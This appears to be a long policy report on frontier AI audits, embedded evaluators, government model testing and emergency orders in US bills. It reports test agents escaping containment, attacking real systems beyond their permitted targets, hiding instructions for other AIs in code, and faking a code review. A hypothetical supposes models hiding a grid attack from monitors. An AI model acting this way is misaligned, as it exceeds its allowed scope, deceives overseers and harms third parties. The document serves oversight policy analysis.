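In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that testers who can only send a model prompts and read its answers will miss problems that testers with access to its internal workings could find. Testers with that access could, for example, retrain the model slightly to bring out behavior that prompting did not reveal. Casper and his colleagues also wanted auditors to see information about how the developer had built and tested the model.

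| Access | What it lets an evaluator check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product responds | What the model can do without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
| Model without safeguards | Its underlying abilities and behavior | Whether the developer's monitoring works, and what has happened in internal use |
| Internal records | Whether the developer did what it claims | Whether the records are complete |
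| Staff interviews | Why the company made its decisions, and which records are missing | Whether employees feel free to speak |

Casper is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 paper led by AVERI, which grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company gives them and can mainly describe a particular system. The paper treats level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced developers, it sets a near-term goal of level 2, which involves more access to private information and a broader look at the company.

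Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4. The paper finds that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. If that is still true when the first IVOs start work, none will be able to promise that Oak has not misled it. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to describe any significant limit on its access, but readers could compare companies more easily if each report also gave an assurance level on a common scale.

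The authors also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its models and software. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. An IVO could issue such findings under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill requires only one report every six months, so Oak could cite an assessment of a model it had since altered.

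### When tests cause harm

The Hugging Face breach and the three break-ins by Anthropic's models began in tests. Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

AISI had its own incident in July, but it had deliberately given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. On July 28, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

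The agents were supposed to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. OpenAI counts 19 events in which agents went beyond these limits, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. Most of those involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the software developer Simon Willison. In one case, an agent hid instructions for other AI systems in a change it proposed to a software project, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. AISI said it had never seen "deception of this severity" aimed at a real person without prompting (Out-Law News).

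Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The only barrier was the wording of the instructions. But AISI had a serious reason for the setup, because an agent that can't download tools may look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators could keep some realism by giving agents a stored copy of the tools they are likely to need, or a connection that reaches only approved addresses.

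The bills would lead to many more tests, and it is not clear that any of them would require evaluators to contain the models. The FRONTIER Act's stated conditions for an IVO's license cover matters such as its methods, staff, funding and conflicts of interest. The under secretary could ask about containment when reviewing an applicant's testing plan, but the yearly auditors would not be licensed or go through such a review. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run the tests, and AISI's experience shows that a government tester can have the same kind of accident.

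Reporting could also be slow. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to report a loss of control within 72 hours of knowing enough to believe an incident has occurred. If one of Oak's models escaped from an IVO's test, the IVO could take days to decide whether to tell Oak. The bill also limits lawsuits against IVOs, so a business damaged by an IVO's test might be unable to recover its losses. Congress could fix most of these problems by requiring evaluators to isolate their tests by default, justify any internet access in writing, monitor outgoing traffic and report escapes directly to the government.

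### Embedded evaluators since September

In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman pledged to give them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask the people who built it about anything odd.

As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

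Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

On October 15, Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its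 models*. METR can tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified. No other evaluator had this level of access at the time. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

METR published its first findings three weeks later, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable and hard to avoid here, because a method that greatly speeds up AI research is both a trade secret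 and a reason to worry. But outsiders still can't check METR's reasoning. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would at least get an unredacted copy of an IVO's report.

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Balesni also said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, interviews are of little use to an evaluator if employees think they could lose their jobs over them.

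On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Four months | OpenAI selects which employees it can interview |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
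| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception | Six weeks | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not announced | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

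OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The FRONTIER Act would require OpenAI to have a yearly audit that checks this.

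## Which government body would test models

Private evaluators can't properly test for every danger. Judging whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work requires classified knowledge of how such weapons are built. Members of Congress have proposed giving at least part of the testing to the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department or a new regulator. For now, federal agencies test models only when developers agree.

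### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the office had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part in evaluations, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

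The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly in testing. The public knows little about the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website in May, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but outsiders cannot check this.

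President Trump created a second channel on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, after withdrawing an earlier version over concerns that it might hurt American competitiveness (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026)). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities (the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", a group meant to help secure critical infrastructure.

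The order sets deadlines for agencies but requires nothing of developers, and it rules out using the framework to justify mandatory licensing or approval. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers.

In August, the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it kept the tests and the threshold for which models are covered classified, according to The Next Web. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on August 4 to review the current draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to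 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review takes or what happens when the NSA finds a problem.

Developers may feel they have less choice than "voluntary" suggests. The administration forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, but Transformer reports that CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and others were fighting over.

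The White House Accord of September 29 doesn't provide for government testing. The companies agreed to outside audits and promised to try to keep their systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor those promises (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)).

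On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles. The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). It will also review how companies report breaches and recommend improvements that need no new law. Its announced tasks do not include testing models. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, when the new Congress will be starting work on its bills.

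### The Senate's 2024 bill

The idea of government approval for frontier models predates the current debate. On December 19, 2024, Sen. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), or S. 5616, with Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrats Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, and Angus King, a Maine independent. The bill lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

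The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. It used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The office would have had a year to design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The test had to compare what a person could do with and without the model, so a model would not fail merely for repeating dangerous material from a textbook.

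Developers would have run the test themselves and sent in the results. The office could then start a review, ask for more material and, within 90 days, decide whether the safeguards were good enough. If they weren't, the under secretary could ban the model's release but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for another review and could appeal to the commerce secretary, each with its own 90-day limit. Suppose Oak, the invented very large developer, gave notice on March 1 and received a ban at the end of May. If it then used both options in turn, it might not have a final answer until late November.

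The bill had two weaknesses. It relied on developers to run the test honestly, although the office could request further evidence. It also prohibited the release of a model only after the under secretary had banned it, so a developer could have argued that it was free to release a model while the office was still reviewing it. The commerce secretary could have fixed this second weakness by setting timelines in regulations.

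### The rival designs in Congress

| Proposal | Agency | When it would look | What it would see | Time limit | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024, lapsed) | New review office in Commerce | Before release | The developer's test results, and other material on request | 90 days | The office could ban release |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | Energy Department | From the first steps toward a large training run | Code, training data and weights on request | No fixed review period | Evidence for Congress; no clear power to block the model |
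| American AI Security Act | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Before release, and again after substantial changes | The model, with information on its training, safety tests and planned release | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer would generally have to follow NSA recommendations before release |
| June draft of the Great American AI Act | CAISI, made permanent in name but expiring after three years | At any stage, by agreement | What developers volunteer, plus IVO reports | None | Recommendations, or referral of violations to the attorney general |
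| FRONTIER Act and Trahan's Office of AI Security | Commerce Department | Continuously, through IVOs | IVO reports and developers' filings | No review before release | An emergency order if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Warner-Schatz-Kim board | Permanent board in Commerce | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Khanna's regulator | New federal agency | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

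The Hawley-Blumenthal program would start earliest and give the government the most information about models. Its ban on release is aimed at developers that refuse to take part, and it does not appear to cover a model with alarming test results if the developer cooperated. The bill would give the government much better evidence than it has now, but Congress would have to pass another law before the Energy Department could stop a model for failing a test. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

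The Energy Department has practical advantages because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers. Transformer reports that some House members have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or War departments, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. A commerce secretary who helps American companies sell AI abroad may not want to announce that one of their products is dangerous. But testing for loss of control or deception takes other skills, and the Energy Department would have to hire people who have them or borrow CAISI's staff.

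Rep. Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Rep. Mike Lawler on November 10, gives a government agency the most direct influence over a model's release. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. The NSA would then examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

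Under this bill, if Oak gave the NSA access on March 1, the company would have an answer by the end of April. Allowing release by default once the deadline passes protects developers from indefinite delay. But a dangerous model could be released because the NSA was short of staff, and an administration opposed to regulation could make the law ineffective by letting each deadline pass. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the NSA to tell the intelligence committees whenever it let a review lapse.

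The NSA knows more than any civilian office about breaking into computers, but it would need help from other agencies to judge a model's advice on growing viruses. It also collects intelligence from foreign networks, so it has a use for a model that finds unknown security holes and might prefer to keep some test findings secret rather than have the developer fix the problem.

The June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives was gentler. It would have written CAISI into law and told it to evaluate American and foreign systems, develop voluntary standards and license IVOs, but it gave CAISI no power to demand a model from an unwilling developer. CAISI's director would have had a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could have sent assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would have helped in June, when CAISI had the test results but little part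 in the decision, though the seat would not have given CAISI a veto.

One clause in the draft could have made CAISI's findings hard to use. If a company gave CAISI information in connection with CAISI's duties, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it related to. If CAISI learned from a voluntary test that Oak's model gave good instructions for making a nerve agent, the Commerce Department might have been unable to use that finding to restrict the model. The clause was presumably meant to encourage companies to share information. But the draft also had CAISI refer problems from IVO reports to the attorney general, and a developer could have argued that the clause protected those reports too. Any later bill that codifies CAISI should limit the protection to voluntary cooperation and exclude evidence of imminent danger.

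Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House Science Committee approved unanimously over the summer. It would give CAISI a legal basis, so a future administration could not abolish the office without Congress, though it could still ignore the office's advice. The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

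The FRONTIER Act shifted the main regulatory work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Trahan's Office of AI Security would follow the same approach, in which the government supervises licensed private evaluators instead of approving each model itself. The number of tests the office would run with its own staff depends on the text of Trahan's revision.

Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, all Democrats, back a permanent AI safety board within the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK. A board can be harder for a president to control than a single director if its members come from both parties and serve fixed terms. That protection weakened in 2025, when the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such bodies while the members' lawsuits continued.

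Rep. Ro Khanna's proposed agency would be the most ambitious of these if he means his comparison with nuclear energy and aviation literally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor before it can operate, and the FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. If an AI agency had similar powers, developers would need its approval before releasing a model. The agency would need rules, buildings and several hundred specialists, so it would be unlikely to start work before the next generation of models was released. Khanna could shorten the wait by moving CAISI into the new agency.

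Klobuchar's bill would also require developers to work with government experts to test and verify models, according to Hindustan Times. It was unclear from the September accounts of the negotiations which agency would employ those experts.

Later bills kept much of S. 5616. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act use its computing threshold, and the FRONTIER Act also has an under secretary at Commerce. Gottheimer's bill kept the review before release but shortened it and added a default in the developer's favor. It also made the most important improvement, replacing the developer's self-test with direct government access to the model. The FRONTIER Act dropped the review before release but covers loss of control, which the office proposed in 2024 could not have required developers to test for. Romney and his colleagues also wanted sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check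 the identity of foreign customers, while the main testing bills of 2026 concentrate on developers.

### Money, pay and staff

| Body or proposal | Funding | Staffing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million appropriated, plus about $5 million from a federal loan | Less than a third of the UK institute's staff |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Existing office written into law |
| S. 5616 | $50 million | Up to 50 people hired outside normal civil service rules |
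| June draft | $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | Specialists paid up to the vice president's salary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | More than three times CAISI's staff |

CAISI's current funding is given as either $10 million or $15 million. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, uses $15 million and calls all of it an appropriation. Transformer explains that Congress appropriated $10 million and that the other $5 million is one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The appropriation has not changed in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The proposed $100 million would therefore be ten times what Congress provides now, or nearly seven times CAISI's total funding.

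The British figures in the table are estimates. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, which implies $80 million. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which gives a little under $90 million if it was counting the loan. By either estimate, Britain spends several times as much as the United States on testing models that mostly come from American companies.

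A bill that authorizes $100 million doesn't provide the money, because Congress decides spending in separate appropriations bills. At the committee's markup, Obernolte proposed raising the figure in H.R. 9363 to $100 million but withdrew his amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. House rules were also an obstacle, because the Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling for the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's likely next chair, said she would have supported the amendment, so the two people best placed to ask for more money agree on the rough amount.

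The June draft would have let CAISI collect fees from IVOs and large developers and spend them without a yearly vote in Congress. Fees would make testing less vulnerable to budget cuts, but they would also make a government tester partly dependent on the industry. It would still be less dependent than an IVO, because companies could not switch to another tester.

Pay is as difficult a problem as the budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the government struggles to recruit testers who can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants people to come for "tours of duty" and then return to industry. The draft would have let CAISI pay specialists up to the vice president's salary, just under $300,000. That is much more than most federal scientists earn but far less than a leading AI company pays a senior researcher. Short tours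 would bring in current knowledge, but testers may soon seek jobs at the companies whose models they tested.

CAISI still has good people. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July, and Transformer reports that observers rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. But its leadership has been unstable. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. A larger budget won't attract many experts if they expect the White House to dismiss the director.

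The workload could grow quickly under a compulsory system. CAISI has done about 40 evaluations, or about two a month since its first agreements. If five developers each released one new or substantially changed model a month, Gottheimer's bill would require five reviews a month, or 60 a year, each with a deadline. The definition of a substantial change will therefore matter almost as much as the budget.

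### Clearances, political control and leaks

Gottheimer said on November 17 that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk). He has a strong case on weapons. A private biologist can tell whether a model explains a published method well, while someone with access to classified research can also tell whether it has produced information the government has kept secret for decades. The NSA can compare a model's hacking with what foreign intelligence services are known to do.

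His argument about capacity is weaker, because CAISI is short of money and leadership, while private evaluators can hire faster and pay better. The government can also give their staff security clearances, as it does for hundreds of thousands of defense contractors. And they can study many dangers without clearances, such as whether a model cheats on tests or whether its developer's monitoring would detect an escape.

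Critics of government testing worry more about politics. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, said people hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. An official with the power to block releases could also use it against a company that had annoyed the president. Transformer reports that Burns was removed partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

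Others think that closeness to the president could bring the office more money and attention. The events of June give this view some support, since CAISI was somewhat independent and hardly anyone listened to it. But the office could lose that influence if it lost the president's favor. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter lets officials make decisions in secret and neglects privacy and civil rights.

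Supporters of a government tester can answer that Congress can constrain an agency in ways it can't easily constrain a private firm. It can question officials under oath, require them to publish their reasons, and let companies challenge a ban in court. S. 5616 had some of these checks, including yearly figures for Congress on the number of reviews and their outcomes. Its appeals process was less convincing, because appeals would have gone to the commerce secretary, who is the under secretary's boss. A bill that gives an agency power over releases needs to let companies appeal to someone the president can't dismiss.

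Leaks are another concern, especially under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let the Energy Department demand model weights. A government store of every leading American model would be a major target for spies. In 2017 criminals and foreign states used hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack, which relied on one of them, disrupted hospitals across Britain.

The usual answer is to leave the weights with the developer, though developers can't keep them perfectly safe either. Government testers could work on the developer's computers, or on sealed machines that the developer helps to guard, and take away only their results. This wouldn't suit every test, because a company could watch the testers, and some classified questions can't be typed into a company's system. A law could allow the government to take weights only for tests that can't be done this way, and require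 it to delete them afterward.

### What a review would cost in time

A compulsory review would delay models that turn out to be harmless, including models that help hospitals and utilities find security holes before criminals do. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender. If Oak earns $10 billion a year from its models and a new one would add $2 billion a year, a 60-day wait would cost it about $330 million in sales. The delay might also give a foreign rival time to catch up.

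The harm from delaying release is probably smaller than this suggests. Developers spend weeks on their own safety tests, and the government could run its tests at the same time if it got access early enough. A compulsory system could also copy the executive order's arrangement for giving selected operators of critical infrastructure a model before everyone else. Hospitals could then fix their systems before the general release.

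Companies also cannot always release a model promptly when no review is required. The administration suspended Anthropic's models without a testing law, a published standard or a deadline. A company might reasonably prefer a fixed 30-day review to the chance of an unexpected ban. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the June order, though formally voluntary, already sets up much of the process for reviewing models before release. Gottheimer's bill would make that process compulsory and give it a time limit.

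### Sharing the work between government and private testers

Most of these arguments concern who is best at a particular job, so several people have suggested dividing the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the June order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers as assessors. These centers are private nonprofits that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

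These centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity, which answers most of Gottheimer's objection. They also don't depend on fees from developers, but their money comes from the agencies whose decisions they would inform, so the plan does less to reduce political pressure. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts.

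In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). Private firms can build such tests faster than a small office can. But the arrangement needs safeguards. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, and a company that helps write the government's test, or has a large stake in the firm that does, could learn how to pass it.

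Congress could also combine two of its bills. The NSA would test models for weapons and hacking before release, as Gottheimer wants, and IVOs would examine the developer's safeguards and internal use under the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors would need to settle what happens when the NSA and an IVO disagree. Suppose the NSA had no objection to Oak's new model, but an IVO found that Oak's monitoring would not detect the model escaping. As the bills stand, only the NSA's opinion would affect the release, so Oak could start selling the model immediately.

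## Orders, shutdowns and penalties after a dangerous finding

If an evaluator discovers a new danger after customers have started using a model, it is too late for a pre-release review to help, and the government needs a legal way to stop the model or make the developer fix it. The bills differ on how serious the danger would have to be before the government could act, and on how soon a judge would review the evidence.

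### One emergency under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose an IVO is assessing a model that Oak, the invented very large developer, sells to customers and uses for its own research. On June 1, 2029, the IVO concludes that copies of the model have prepared a working attack on a regional power grid and hidden it from Oak's monitors. The damage could exceed $1 billion, and the IVO considers the risk imminent. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, events could then go like this:

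- June 4: The IVO's 72 hours for referring the matter to the commerce secretary run out.
- June 6: The secretary serves Oak with a provisional order suspending the model, which takes effect immediately.
- June 9: The secretary's deadline for sending the order to four congressional committees passes.
- June 16: Oak requests a hearing on the last day it can.
- July 16: The secretary holds the hearing and rules against Oak, again on the last possible day.
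- July 18: The secretary issues a final order, three days before the provisional one would lapse.
- October 16: The final order lapses, unless the secretary has renewed it for up to 90 more days.

The secretary would not have to act on the IVO's referral, and the bill sets no deadline for considering it. Oak would normally get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem before the secretary issued a provisional order. If the danger were too imminent to allow this, the secretary could skip the step but would have to explain why in writing.

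An order could be narrower than a full shutdown. The secretary could forbid Oak to give the model internet access, or limit it to certain customers until Oak added a particular safeguard. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so Oak could not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and selling it under a new name.

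The deadlines also restrict the government. If the secretary had not ruled on the hearing by July 21, the provisional order would lapse after 45 days. The secretary could not then issue a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force. A second provisional order would need materially different facts. A slow hearing could therefore allow a dangerous model back on the market. Congress could prevent this by extending the provisional order until the secretary rules.

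Oak could not challenge the provisional order in court until July 18, six weeks after it took effect, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. If the suspended model earned $2 billion a year, Oak would lose about $230 million in sales by then. After the final order, Oak could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. Either side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment.

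| Stage | Who decides | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | Commerce secretary | The secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent |
| Hearing | Secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary appoints | The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order |
| Final order and each renewal | Secretary | The secretary must make a written finding based on the facts |
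| Request to lift the order | Secretary, within 14 days | The bill assigns no burden, but Oak would need to show that the danger had passed |
| Lawsuit against a final order | District court in Washington | Oak would have to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful |
| Lawsuit to enforce an order | District court in Washington | The attorney general must show that Oak violated the order or was about to |

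The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase is the standard for suspending a contractor and means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If the same meaning applied here, the secretary could win the hearing with much less than proof that a catastrophe was likely. The secretary would also be judging their own order, so Oak's first independent hearing would be in court.

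Even there, Oak would start at a disadvantage. Judges can often pause a government order while a case continues if the challenger seems likely to win. Under the bill, the court could pause a final order only after ruling it arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. That is reasonable when the alternative might be a blackout, but it makes the quality of the secretary's evidence very important. The secretary could renew the order every 90 days without limit, though each renewal would need a new finding and Oak could challenge each one in court.

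The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so the public might know little about the first six weeks. Congress would be the main check during that period.

### Weaknesses that are not yet emergencies

Most of what evaluators find will be less dramatic than an attack on a power grid. Suppose the IVO discovered that an update had caused Oak's filter to miss half of all questions about biological weapons, but nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness. Oak would have to reply to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill as introduced doesn't clearly require it to follow them.

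A court could order Oak to comply with the bill's provisions on audits, reports and IVOs, and could enforce a promise Oak made in its safety framework. But the bill sets no fine for failing to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and it gives the Commerce Department no express power to order a better filter before the danger becomes imminent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says, as a criticism, that everything "with actual teeth" in the bill applies only when there is catastrophic risk. Fathom wanted earlier powers for a similar reason.

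Delay is especially dangerous with biological weapons, because an emergency order can stop a model from answering more questions but can't take back the information it has already given.

Trahan's revision would add corrective orders, which could require repairs before a danger is imminent. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that she had not released the full text. The text will need to specify who can issue a corrective order, on what evidence, and whether a developer can contest the order before paying for the repair. A corrective order costs the developer less than a shutdown, so Congress could reasonably allow it on weaker evidence. In the January example, the government could give Oak two weeks to repair the filter while the model stayed on sale with its biology features turned off.

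The introduced bill may already give the secretary more power than its critics assume. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, these definitions would let the secretary suspend any model that presents such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. Oak would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress should settle the question in the bill's text, because the two readings give the secretary very different powers.

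### Other ways to halt a model

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | What would have to happen first | How long the halt could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk from one of three causes | Not reported |
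| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A covered incident | No limit in the bill |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, by attaching recommendations to a release | A review before release | Generally until the developer follows the recommendations |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The ban would come from the law itself | A developer's failure to comply with the testing program | Until the developer complies |
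| SAFE AI Act outline | Awaits bill text | A danger that justifies the emergency power | Awaits bill text |

Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, brings in a judge at the start. The Commerce Department would presumably have to prove its case before Oak lost any sales, whereas under the FRONTIER Act Oak could lose six weeks of sales first. The White House would also find it harder to pressure a judge than a commerce secretary.

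The disadvantage of requiring a judge's approval is that it can delay a suspension. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, but a judge with no technical staff might hesitate if Oak's engineers insist that the model is safe. A compromise would let the secretary suspend a model for a week and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

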